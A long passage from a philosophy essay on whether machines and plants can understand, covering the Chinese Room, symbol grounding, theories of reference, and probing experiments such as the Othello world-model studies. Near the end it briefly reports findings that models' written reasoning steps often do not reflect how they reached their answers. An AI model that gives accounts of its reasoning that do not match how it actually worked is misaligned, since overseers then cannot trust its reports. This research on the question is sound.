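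The control plants also behaved differently from Gagliano's. They grew only slightly more often towards the last light, and in most conditions the tendency was too weak to distinguish from chance. This undermines an assumption behind the original result, but it also makes the replication less decisive, because learning is hard to detect when the plants have hardly any tendency for it to overcome. Markel also had to use a different variety of pea, and excluded about 40 per cent of the plants because they grew too fast or too slowly.

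Gagliano's team blamed the failure on the lighting, but in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'* (2020), Markel compared the two set-ups and argued that their differences could not explain it. Older studies add little support. *Debunking a myth*, a critique of claims about plant consciousness, cites Adelman's review of studies mostly from the 1960s. Some had positive results, but nobody had replicated any of them.

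So the mimosas are better evidence of plant learning than the peas, and they show habituation. Even a successful pea experiment would not distinguish plants from machines, because artificial networks can also implement associative learning, as Gagliano and colleagues themselves note. Anyone who accepts associative learning as a mark of cognition in peas needs another reason to deny cognition to a machine that learns this way.

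### Other boundaries

Some philosophers look for that further reason in the meaning of a system's internal states. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa hold that cognitive processes involve representations whose content doesn't derive from anyone's conventions or use. They developed this requirement partly to argue that notebooks and similar tools are not parts of a person's mind. Their test excludes any computer whose symbols all have meaning only because of how people use them, however well it learns, but it doesn't exclude computers merely for being made of silicon.

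Pamela Lyon starts from biology. She treats cognition as a natural function that helps organisms cope with their surroundings, and she tries to understand it in simple creatures before considering human minds. This makes bacteria central examples and leaves computers at the edge of the subject. It is a sensible way to study how cognition evolved, but it doesn't show that only organisms can have cognition.

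Cameron Buckner has proposed treating cognition as a cluster of properties that tend to occur together, such as learning quickly and being sensitive to context. No single property is essential, so a computer could count as a cognizer if it had enough of the cluster, even if it lacked something that every animal has. This suits a spectrum better than SIRAL does, because the brainless frog could get some credit for what it does. But people can disagree about how much of the cluster is enough.

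### Kim's three dimensions

Each of these accounts concerns where cognition begins. In *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* (2026), Chang-Eop Kim questions whether one scale can describe understanding at all. A scalar is a single quantity, such as temperature. Kim thinks people have argued about the Chinese Room for so long partly because they use "understanding" for several different things.

Kim also argues that the Chinese Room depends more than some thought experiments do on a particular picture of how the machine works, in which a person turns the pages of a fixed rulebook. The trolley problem, by contrast, works equally well whatever technology it involves. Someone must choose whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five, and the choice is just as hard if the tram is a self-driving car.

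In that picture, someone wrote the rules in advance, and the symbols have no relations to one another beyond those the rules state. The person also can't tell whether a question is about emotions or geography, and it makes no difference to him. Both features fit the AI of 1980. But training gives related words related internal states in a language model, and there is limited evidence that some models' reports about their own states depend on those states. Kim concludes that the picture no longer fits, so people's reaction to the room is a poor guide to language models.

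Kim doesn't claim to have refuted Searle, and the diagnosis explains the room's appeal better than it undermines the argument. If the man kept rewriting the rulebook, the room would be less static, but he still wouldn't learn what the symbols meant.

Kim proposes replacing the question of whether a system understands with three questions, and writes understanding as *U* = (*S*, *M*, *P*):

- *S*, the structural dimension, is how far the system's internal states preserve relations between things in the world.
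- *M*, the self-modelling dimension, is how far the system has access to its own states, so that its reports about them change when they do.
- *P*, the phenomenal dimension, is whether there is subjective experience.

Kim states the structural condition mathematically. Let *f*(*w*) be the internal state that represents a thing *w*. The condition is that, for any *a* and *b*, *R*<sub>Z</sub>(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)) ≈ *R*<sub>W</sub>(*a*, *b*), where *R*<sub>W</sub> measures a relation between the things and *R*<sub>Z</sub> measures the corresponding relation between their internal states. If the things are cities and the relation is nearness, the states for Paris and Brussels should be closer together than the states for Paris and Tokyo.

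This is not understanding by itself. Kim acknowledges the point with another thermostat, which tracks temperature without understanding heat. The minimum for self-modelling is that shifting a system's internal state toward a particular concept makes the system report that concept more often than a random shift of similar size does.

Kim places the Chinese Room near zero on structure and self-modelling but high on experience, because the man in it is conscious. Current language models have substantial structure, a little self-modelling and an unknown amount of experience. The "stochastic parrot" of Bender and colleagues would be near zero on all three. Kim takes the room to show that experience without the other two isn't understanding.

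That reading mixes up the man and the room. The man is conscious, but he also knows a great deal about the world, including what a hamburger is. If his consciousness counts towards the room's score, his knowledge should count too. If only the rulebook's contribution counts, the room shouldn't get a high score for experience.

The room's low score for structure is also doubtful. Searle supposed that its answers were as good as a native speaker's. Rules that could answer any question about which Chinese cities are near each other would have to preserve the distances somehow. A list with a separate answer for every possible question might avoid this, but there are far too many questions to list. A rulebook good enough for Searle's story would probably have a good deal of structure.

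### Ranking minds

The three dimensions are useful even if Kim misplaces the Chinese Room. A chess master may see at a glance that a position is lost without being able to say why, which Kim describes as high structure and low self-modelling. A honeybee's waggle dance conveys the distance, direction and quality of a food source to other bees, but nobody knows whether the bee experiences anything. A language model represents far more than the bee does, and whether it experiences anything is equally uncertain. To rank them on a single spectrum, we would have to decide how much each dimension matters.

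Hayles wrote in 2018 that plants are minimally cognitive, while humans and other primates are very sophisticated cognizers. That ranking is easy because people exceed plants on almost any dimension. Ranking a mimosa against a language model is harder. A single scale also fits badly with Hayles's view that every organism has its own umwelt, or perceived world, and that no species' view is the true one by which to judge the others.

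Kim's dimensions also may not be the right ones. None of them measures what Deacon and the enactivists care about most, which is whether anything can go well or badly for the system. A bacterium would score low on structure and presumably zero on self-modelling, but it can starve. The dimensions may not be independent, either. Kim suggests that self-modelling may require structure, because a system without internal structure would have nothing worth reporting.

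### Differences of degree and of kind

Using several scales also helps explain how a difference of degree can hide a difference in kind. A painter can add detail to a picture of a fire without making it any warmer. Similarly, a machine might gain structure without getting any closer to something else that understanding requires. Showing that people and machines share one scale therefore doesn't establish that understanding depends on that scale.

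A single scale can also contain a difference in kind, as it does when Searle puts a computer's understanding at zero. This makes McCarthy's comparison of thermostats with 0 and 1 awkward for him. Zero belongs in the number system, but having zero of something means having none of it, just as someone with zero children isn't a parent to a very small degree.

Differences of degree can also produce differences in kind, which helps Searle's opponents. Water gets gradually colder and then freezes. Perhaps a system of symbols likewise starts to understand once it is complex enough, in which case a few slips of paper can't show whether a vast system would understand. But people can tell that water has frozen by checking whether it is hard, without measuring its temperature, and there is no equally uncontroversial check for understanding.

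Kim leaves open whether structure and self-modelling would be enough for understanding without experience. If so, language models could already have some understanding, and later ones could have more. If understanding also requires that words mean something to the system itself, more structure will help only if it can give words that meaning.

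## Whether symbols can mean anything to the machine itself

The word "hamburger" on a café menu means something to the people who read it, but nothing to the menu. A waiter who says "hamburger" knows what he is going to fetch. When a chatbot writes that the man didn't eat his hamburger, is its word more like the menu's or the waiter's? Searle thought a computer's words were always like the menu's, with only the derived intentionality that people give them.

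A third possibility, between these two, is that a machine's symbols are about hamburgers whether or not anybody reads them that way, but still mean nothing to the machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a photograph of Alan Turing is about Turing even if everyone who sees it takes him for somebody else. That doesn't make it mean anything to the photograph. So even if a machine's symbols are about the world, it doesn't follow that the machine understands them.

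### A camera and a ticker tape

According to the robot reply, Searle is right about a computer shut in a room but wrong about one with a body. Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen, made or eaten one. Supporters of the reply would give the computer cameras, microphones, wheels and arms so it could learn words as a child does, by seeing and doing.

Searle answered with a modified version of the room, in which the man receives a stream of 0s and 1s on a ticker tape as well as the Chinese characters. His rule book tells him how to use the digits, but he doesn't know that they come from a video camera. When a hamburger appears in front of the camera, he sees only more digits. Searle concluded that sensors give the man more work without increasing his understanding.

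The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed with Searle in 1980 that running the same program as a brain isn't enough for having beliefs. But he thought a computer could have beliefs about the world if it was causally connected to the world in the right way, and that a man reading a tape inside a robot's head was not the right connection. Searle had shown that this one connection fails and inferred that all others would too. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right connections were, so he had exposed a gap in Searle's argument without showing that a robot could have beliefs.

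Fodor later gave a different reply, arguing that a system runs a program only if its symbols directly cause what happens next, with no person in between, so Searle in the room isn't running the program. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate of all the criticisms. It is less convincing than Fodor's earlier point, because people have been running programs by hand since Turing's paper machine.

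The ticker tape example also proves less than it seems. A hamburger reaches a person's brain as electrical pulses in the optic nerve, and someone reading a list of those pulses wouldn't know they came from a hamburger either. Searle could reply that the brain has biological powers that turn the pulses into seeing. But then his argument would depend on those powers, and the ticker tape would only illustrate it.

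### From syntax to breakfast

Margaret Boden objected to an earlier step, Searle's premise that programs are pure syntax. A program makes a machine do things, and she thought these built-in consequences gave the program "a toehold in semantics", of a causal kind. David Chalmers made a related point with a parody in which recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't sufficient for making a cake. Similarly, someone could describe a toaster as a device that rewrites light squares as dark ones, but this doesn't raise a philosophical problem about how syntax produces toast.

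Boden was right that a running computer is more than a set of formal rules, but her point falls far short of explaining how the word "hamburger" could mean anything to it. An instruction that turns a pixel red may mean something like "make this pixel red", because that is what it does. When a chatbot prints "hamburger", it also changes the colour of some pixels, but the word doesn't mean pixels. If causes give the word its meaning, at least some of them must involve hamburgers.

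### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could mean something within a system, instead of having a meaning that is "parasitic" on the meanings in people's heads. He imagined an English speaker trying to learn Chinese using only a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each symbol she looks up leads only to more symbols she doesn't know. Learning the language this way would be very hard, though perhaps not impossible, since cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages in a similar way. They could do so because they already knew a language and had experience of the world.

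Harnad thought a learner with no first language could never get off this "merry-go-round", and that a purely symbolic computer was in the same position. He was also unimpressed by the suggestion that a computer's symbols need only be connected to the world in the right way, because he thought finding that way was almost the whole problem of explaining cognition.

His own proposal had three layers, which would work roughly like this for "hamburger":

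1. The system forms *iconic representations*, which copy the shapes that hamburgers cast on its sensors. These let it judge how alike two hamburgers look.
2. It learns *categorical representations*, which keep only the features that distinguish hamburgers from things it might confuse with them, such as bagels. These let it attach a name to the category.
3. It combines names into *symbolic representations*. Once it has grounded "hamburger" and "cheese", it can learn "cheeseburger" from a description without ever having seen one.

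Harnad expected neural networks to do the learning in the second layer, and networks that label photographs now do something very similar. But he did not think grounding was all there is to understanding, and he later argued that even a robot with grounded symbols would lack the feeling of understanding.

### The octopus on the cable

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the grounding problem to language models with a thought experiment, which *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells. Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it becomes very good at detecting which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. It has learned how people use the signal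 for "coconut" without ever connecting it with coconuts.

Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would give itself away when asked about something unfamiliar, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Language models often answer questions like that plausibly, so the prediction is no longer a good reason to think that systems that learn from text must fail. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore suppose that the castaways might never notice the octopus. This makes the test much more like the Chinese Room, where the answers are perfect and the question is whether they mean anything to whoever produces them.

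Coelho Mollo and Millière call the modern version the vector grounding problem. A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and training gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. The vectors aren't arbitrary in the way the shapes of Chinese characters are, but a system that only relates vectors to one another still seems to be on Harnad's merry-go-round. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five meanings of "grounding" and think only one matters here, a connection between an internal state and what it refers to.

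Whether a model has that connection depends on what makes one thing refer to another, and philosophers disagree about that. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard counts 16 logically possible combinations of views about models and chatbots, but people have defended only five of them.

### Causal chains

According to some theories, a word refers to a thing because the two are causally linked. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that somebody first gives a thing a name and other people then pass it on. His theory was mainly about names, but it extends fairly naturally to words like "hamburger". A woman who has never seen a hamburger, and who thinks hamburgers contain ham, can still talk about them. She got the word from people who got it from others, and the chain leads back to people who were looking at hamburgers.

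Millière and Buckner describe several attempts to extend such chains to language models, whose training text comes from people who have seen hamburgers. However, Kripke required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design serves the same purpose as this intention, because developers build the model to continue patterns of past usage. Jessica Pepp argues that no intention is needed, since even mechanical repetition can pass on a word's reference.

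*Does ChatGPT refer?* (2025) argues that a model's outputs have meaning because its designers intended it to answer questions with true sentences. It rejects the idea that the model's names belong to human chains of reference. On this account, the chatbot's "hamburger" would have a meaning, but one that came from its makers, which is what Searle said about programs.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the view that a language model is a cultural technology, like a printing press, and that even its new sentences can inherit their meaning from human text. They then raise a difficulty for this view. Suppose a chatbot draws a picture out of keyboard characters and makes up a name for one part of it. Nobody has used the name before, so its reference cannot have come from human text. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model,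 unlike a printing press, may have the intention needed to introduce the name, if attributing beliefs and intentions to it is the best way to explain its behaviour.

Causal chains are good at explaining which things a word picks out, but much less good at explaining what it is to understand the word. The woman who has never seen a hamburger understands very little about hamburgers, and the chain doesn't add to her understanding.

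### The company a word keeps

A second family of theories explains meaning by relations within the system. On conceptual role theories, "hamburger" means what it does partly because of its connections with "beef", "bun", "grill" and "lunch". Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that language models can learn such roles from text. They also point out that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful, although no such machine exists for it to refer to. If they are right, Hayles has the argument she needed for her claim that words get meaning from other words.

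These theories are the most favourable to a model trained only on text, but they have problems. If all of a word's connections contribute to its meaning, "hamburger" changes its meaning slightly whenever somebody learns that a new café sells them. Ned Block, who developed a theory of this kind, questioned whether a word's role is its meaning or only helps to determine it. In his version, that role also includes links to the senses and behaviour, and a text-only model has neither in any straightforward way. Searle would also call the relations that make up a word's role just more syntax.

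In *Language Machines* (2025), the literary scholar Leif Weatherby separates language from cognition. He treats language as a cultural system in which signs get their value from one another. On this view, a language model can produce real, meaningful language without simulating a mind. Hayles, by contrast, treats the fluency of language models as evidence of cognition. If Weatherby is right, the chatbot can use the word "hamburger" meaningfully without being a cognizer, so the quality of its sentences can't settle whether it is one.

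### What training selects for

Ruth Millikan, Fred Dretske and others connect meaning to function. Millière and Buckner explain why with the example of a frog whose nerve cells respond to flies and occasionally to bees. If the response meant whatever caused it, it would mean "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. But if evolution preserved the response because it helped frogs catch flies, its function is to detect flies, and responding to a bee is an error.

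Training might give functions to a model's internal states in the same way. Suppose a model is given the sentence "A Hamburger won the marathon," where "Hamburger" means someone from Hamburg, and the state it normally uses for the food becomes active. This is a mistake only if the state's function is to track the food.

A language model's internal states may have functions other than predicting text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that later training on people's rankings of answers also shapes these states, and that people prefer accurate answers. If a model says that hamburgers contain ham, and people prefer an answer that says beef, training strengthens whatever in the model helped to produce the better answer. Some states may therefore acquire the function of tracking facts about hamburgers, as well as facts about the word. They also think that predicting text may be enough by itself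 to give states this kind of function in limited domains, and they cite research that found states corresponding to features of the world.

People can only reward answers they believe, so perhaps the function of these states is to track what people think about hamburgers. The objection is weaker when the reward depends on something other than opinion, as when training rewards a model for writing a program that works.

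Function theories also make meaning depend on history. Swampman is an imaginary being that forms when lightning strikes a swamp and produces, by chance, an exact copy of you. Dretske would say that Swampman has no beliefs, because his states have no history of selection or learning. Dretske thought the states of most machines were fake in a similar way, just as counterfeit money is fake because of where it was printed, even if it looks perfect. But a machine that learns does have a history, so on this theory a trained network may have a better claim to beliefs than Swampman.

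Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that language models understand anything or know what their words mean. A function provides a standard by which a state can be wrong, but it doesn't make the error matter to the system, which Deacon and the enactivists think is necessary for meaning.

### Deference and commitment

Meaning may also depend on belonging to a community of speakers. People routinely use words they couldn't explain. A diner who can't tell brioche from other bread can still order a brioche bun, because she relies on bakers to settle what brioche is. According to Millière and Buckner, the philosopher Emma Borg argued in 2025 that a language model's words have their ordinary meanings through this kind of deference to human practice. But she holds that the model lacks original intentionality, which she thinks agency and conscious understanding require.

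On Borg's view, the chatbot's sentence about the hamburger is meaningful English and can be true or false. This fits how people use chatbots. If a chatbot's answer gives a café's closing time as ten when it is nine, users will say the answer was wrong. But the view gives little support to the claim that the computer is a cognizer, because a misprinted sign on the café's door would be wrong in the same way.

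Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, that language models can't plausibly have those intentions, and that deference to other speakers' usage doesn't make up for the lack. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, think that a correct theory of human language already covers chatbots. They point out that what people say can differ from what they have in mind. A customer who means to order a cheeseburger but says "hamburger" has ordered a hamburger. This shows that an intention to say something else doesn't change what the words mean, but not that words could have meaning without any intentions, since the customer did intend to speak English and order lunch.

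The philosopher Robert Brandom requires more of a speaker than deference. He holds that to grasp a concept is to take part in giving and asking for reasons. A waiter who says the hamburger contains no nuts has made a commitment, so a customer can ask how he knows and blame him if he is wrong. Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that only the human in a conversation with a language model takes part in this practice. The model can produce reasons when challenged, but people decide whether the reasons are good and answer for the consequences.

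Fenoglio says this would remain true however capable the models became, because taking part in such a practice depends on social standing, not ability. He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines that standing. His account of who is responsible for a false claim about nuts is reasonable, but it is less convincing about meaning. A two-year-old who points at a plate and says "more hamburger" bears hardly any responsibility for what she says, but she plainly means something by it.

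### Getting round the grounding problem

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models bypass the grounding problem without solving it. People have already connected their words with the world by seeing, handling and discussing things, and models rely on what those people wrote.

They compare two routes to an answer. Let *h* be the situation of someone who wants to know whether hamburgers contain ham. On the human route, this person consults what others have written and interprets it, which gives a set of propositions *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*). On the machine route, the person types a prompt, the model returns a string of tokens, and the person interprets the string, which gives another set, *P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*). The model's answer is sound if

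*P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) ⊆ *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*),

that is, if it contains nothing that the human route wouldn't also support. Anything else counts as a hallucination, even if it happens to be true. People also have a direct link to the world through experience, which the machine route lacks.

This makes the position precise but doesn't prove it. Floridi and his colleagues drew the diagram so that the user interprets the tokens, and someone who thinks the model interprets its own tokens would draw it differently. They also write that "inheritance is not possession", meaning that the model benefits from grounding that isn't its own. But people who inherit a house do possess it, and most of what anyone knows about Antarctica is knowledge inherited from other people's reports.

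Floridi and his colleagues have a good answer to the example of Antarctica. Someone who reads about it has already seen ice and felt cold, and can build on those experiences as Harnad's system builds "cheeseburger" on "hamburger" and "cheese". A model trained only on text has nothing comparable to build on. This leaves open whether a model that can see would.

### Pictures, tools and robots

Floridi and his colleagues think giving a model pictures changes very little. A photograph of a coffee cup is a representation that people made with a device, so a model that connects it with the word "cup" has only connected two representations. They say the same about web search results and data from a robot's sensors. They accept that some systems align words with pictures quite well. In one study they discuss, a matching scene helped a model predict the right word more than word associations alone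 would explain. Disabling the parts of the model that carried information from the scene made its predictions worse.

Their argument seems to exclude too much. The image on a person's retina is also a pattern that light produces, yet nobody concludes that people only connect patterns with words. And a camera above a grill can register a hamburger without a human author reporting that one is there. Floridi and his colleagues reply that robots process representations and lack the "experiential" access that people have. But this reply changes the requirement from a causal connection with the world to experience of it, and a robot could have that connection without the experience.

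It isn't obvious that conscious experience would give a machine's words meaning. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, imagines someone who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The copier is conscious and acts on purpose, but the signs mean nothing to him. Krzanowski concludes that a conscious language model might not mean anything by its words unless its beliefs could be right or wrong for the model itself. *Understanding without Consciousness* (2026) argues that consciousness isn't necessary, and that Searle confused competence in handling meanings with conscious awareness of them. Both could be right, in which case experience is neither sufficient nor necessary for a robot's words to have meaning.

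Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly conclude that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. A model that matches photographs with captions may have learned only which pixels go with which words, while a text-only model might acquire the right functions from people's feedback. On their account, grounding depends on whether success in dealing with the world has shaped the model's internal states.

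Tools can give a chatbot some causal connection to the things its words refer to. If it orders a hamburger through a delivery service, its word has an effect that involves a hamburger, so Boden's causal toehold extends beyond the screen. If developers also train the model on whether the right food arrived, its internal states come to depend on what was delivered. For a causal or functional theory, this is a real improvement. It makes little difference to a conceptual role theory, and none to Fenoglio, since a customer who receives the wrong food will still complain to the company, not the chatbot.

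A robot cook that learned from its results would be a stronger case. It would see the hamburgers, use what it saw to decide when to turn them, and adjust its methods when it burned one. If it reported that a hamburger was ready, the report would be about that hamburger, and a listener who took it to be about another would be mistaken. This seems enough for meaning that doesn't depend on an interpreter. Searle would still deny that the robot understood its report, and an enactivist would point out that burning a hamburger does the robot no harm.

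## What experiments show about pattern matching and comprehension

No experiment on the robot cook would change Searle's mind, because his argument allows for perfect answers, and he would call anything researchers found inside the robot more syntax. The popular claim that language models "only match patterns" is easier to test, because it is about how the models produce their answers.

### What an experiment could settle

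The crudest form of pattern matching is looking up answers. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine, now called Blockhead, that holds intelligent conversations by searching a database of all possible exchanges. Language models are not Blockheads, although they do memorise some passages word for word. Millière and Buckner cite studies showing that the models also write text that appears nowhere in their training data, and that they can memorise only a limited amount.

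A subtler version of the claim is that the models only link particular contents with one another. A model trained on many uses of "Curiosity killed the cat" will add "cat" after "Curiosity killed the", but this link is useless for anything else. By contrast, someone who knows that a man will leave if his hamburger is burnt, and that it is burnt, can infer that he will leave. The same form of inference works on any subject. The philosopher Nicholas Shea calls the first kind of process content-specific and the second non-content-specific. If language models have procedures of the second kind, they do more than match patterns in this sense.

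The answer matters to functionalists, because they think understanding depends on how a system is organised inside. It also matters to Hayles, whose criteria include flexible responses. It matters less to enactivists, who think understanding requires having something to lose, which general procedures would not give a machine.

We can't tell whether a model can reason just from how developers train it. The argument that a model can't reason because its training rewards predicting the next token is an example of the redescription fallacy. It also leaves out the later training, which rewards other things, such as helpful answers. A student who works only for marks may learn chemistry or may learn to guess what the examiner wants, and we can't tell which from the marking scheme. For the same reason, the training goal doesn't show that a model *can* reason.

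Test results don't settle the matter either, because performance can differ from competence. A model may fail for a reason unrelated to the ability being tested, or pass because the questions were in its training data. For example, linguists test whether a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" or "is". A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun will choose "is". One that chooses "are" may have learned the grammar or seen many similar sentences. To find out which, researchers trained models only on text in which every subject was next to its verb. The models still chose the right verb when many words separated it from its subject, so they could not have been relying on remembered examples.

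### Reading a network's states and changing them

Researchers can also look for the grammar inside the network. They give it sentences with singular and plural subjects and record its activations, which are the numbers its units produce as it processes them. They then train a small separate program, called a probe, to predict from these numbers alone whether the subject was singular or plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the network's activations contain that information.

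A network might not use the information in its activations, however, so researchers also alter the activations and see how the output changes. When one group erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activations, the model got worse at matching verbs to subjects, which showed that the information had been affecting its output.

Researchers can also use interventions to trace a mistake to its source. Suppose a model writes "The key to the cabinets are missing", and the probe detects a plural subject in its activations. If researchers shift the activations towards the singular and the model now writes "is", the incorrect internal state probably caused the error. Millière and Buckner would count this as evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject, as long as some theory explains what the state is supposed to track. This is useful to Hayles, who thinks interpretation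 requires the possibility of error.

Searle could accept every such result, because an intruder who swapped one of the man's slips could change the room's answer without teaching him any Chinese.

### A board that nobody showed the network

The best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the trapped discs change colour. One move can change several discs, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is on each square.

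Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million such lists of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The move it ranked most likely was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check whether it had memorised games, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it. That copy made illegal moves 0.02 per cent of the time when tested on games that were not in its training data.

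They then trained probes to tell from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe misclassified 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with 26 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. They also altered the activations so that the probe showed a different disc on one square, and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the model averaged 0.12 mistakes, against 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked just as well in another 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach. This last result is the most impressive because the model could not have seen those positions in training.

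*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the finding with an analogy. In it, you are playing Othello while a bird outside keeps calling out legal moves. You look and find that the bird has laid out two sorts of seeds in a grid that matches your board. Li and colleagues did the equivalent of swapping one seed and hearing the calls change.

At first, only fairly complex probes could find the board in the model. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that much simpler probes also work when trained to detect "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The model represents each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move, so the simple probes had failed because the researchers had labelled the discs by colour.

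In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models. After training on enough games, all of them made illegal moves less than 0.1 per cent of the time, but the error rate rose to about 3 to 6 per cent when they had to produce two moves in a row. Yuan and Søgaard could also match one model's internal states to another's, in some cases with 99 per cent accuracy, without specifying in advance which states corresponded. They concluded that the models had all learned the layout of the board. That is the obvious explanation, but the match between models doesn't by itself show what their internal states represent.

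The internal board is not perfect. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained Othello models further to output the whole board. The boards were often wrong, but many of the wrong boards allowed the same next moves as the right ones, so the models had recovered "enough of" the board to predict legal moves. This conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to, because an error of 1.7 per cent per square amounts to about one wrong square per board. Other researchers have described the Othello model as a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules. There is also no evidence that it tries out future moves on its internal board, as a person planning a game would.

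Even an imperfect board shows that a system trained only to predict the next symbol can form a model of what produced the symbols. The claim that it can't was part of the case for calling language models "stochastic parrots". But the experiment doesn't show that any particular chatbot has such a model of restaurants. It also doesn't affect Searle's argument, since the operator of Turing's paper machine could keep an accurate table of 64 squares without knowing that the table recorded a game.

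### Maps of places and dates

Othello has a few fixed rules, unlike the world that people write about. The nearest equivalent for ordinary language is a study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, which Kim describes. They used simple probes to read the geographical coordinates of places and the dates of historical events from the activations of Llama 2, a family of language models trained only on text. When they altered the neurons involved, the models' answers about space and time changed systematically.

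Text contains a map because people constantly write about which places are close to which. Anyone with a table of the distances between European cities can draw a reasonable map of Europe without having been there. But Llama 2 had to extract the map from sentences about trains, wars and holidays. This counts against the view that language models learn only which words go together, and against Hayles's remark that they have a model of language but not of the world. Harnad could reply that the learner with a Chinese dictionary might also draw such a map without knowing that the dots were cities.

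### Do different models find the same world?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They argued that as models improve, those trained on pictures and those trained on text represent things internally in increasingly similar ways, because they are all converging on one statistical model of reality. Kim finds this persuasive because the world seems to be the only thing that such different models have in common.

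Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the measurements score larger models as more similar even if there is no connection between them. One reason is that larger models use more numbers to represent each item, which makes chance resemblances stronger. Another is that researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so models with more layers have more chances of a good match by luck.

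The remedy is to measure how much similarity arises by chance. The researchers take a set of pictures and their captions, shuffle them so that the captions no longer belong to the pictures, and calculate the similarity again, many times over. They then count only the similarity above that level:

*s*<sub>cal</sub> = max((*s* − *τ*) / (*s*<sub>max</sub> − *τ*), 0)

Here *s* is the measured similarity, *s*<sub>max</sub> is the highest possible score, and *τ* is the score that shuffled pairs exceed about 5 per cent of the time. If two models score 0.7 out of 1 and *τ* is 0.6, the corrected score is only 0.25.

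Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using 1,024 pictures with accompanying text. On a standard measure of overall similarity, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. But the correlation stayed near 0.85 on a measure of how much the two models' nearest neighbours for each item overlap. Chance had little effect on this measure to begin with, because with ten neighbours for each of 1,024 items, unrelated models would share only 1 per cent of them.

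So a vision model and a language model may both place a hamburger near a cheeseburger and a hot dog, but differ in how far they place all three from a cathedral. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It still gives functionalists some support, because it means a system trained on text can recover some of the same relations as one trained on pictures.

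*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence doesn't justify the further claim that the models represent one shared reality. Kim's reason for making that claim is also doubtful, because the world isn't the only thing the models have in common. People took the photographs and wrote the text, and they tend to photograph and write about the same things together. A hamburger may be near chips in both kinds of model because people serve them together, which is a fact about the world, or because people like to mention and photograph them together, which is a narrower fact about people.

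### Can models report their own states?

A chatbot that says "I was thinking about ships" may just be writing what a person would write. To test whether such reports reflect anything more, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, added the pattern of activity for a concept such as "ships" or "telescopes" to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Kim reports that the most capable model named the right concept about 20 per cent of the time under the best conditions. That rate is low, but well above the rate for random changes of the same size.

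In another of Lindsey's experiments, the researchers inserted a word into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually treated the word as a mistake. When they also added the matching concept to its earlier activations, it accepted the word as its own. The text was the same both times, so the model's answer depended on its internal state.

Other results are mixed. Felix Binder and colleagues found that models could predict their own behaviour on simple tasks better than other models could predict it. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-takers, although no training example had described them that way. But Siyuan Song and colleagues tested 21 openly available models and found no sign of privileged access to their own knowledge of language. A model's answers to questions about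 grammar predicted its own word probabilities no better than they predicted those of a similar model. Kim points out that Lindsey's strongest results came from more capable models than the ones Song tested, and that the tests measured different things.

The positive results show that models' statements about themselves are not all copied from how people talk about themselves, but they don't show that these statements are reliable. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. These steps would be good evidence of how a model reached its answer if the answer depended on them. Millière and Buckner cite studies in which the validity of the steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the answer was right. Some models did better after training on steps that made no sense. A clear explanation from a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that it reached its answer that way.

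None of this is a problem for Searle, who could add a rule to the book that tells the man to pass out the symbols for "I am thinking about ships" whenever a certain tally is high. The report would be accurate, but the man wouldn't know what it meant.

### Transparent bags and heavy feathers

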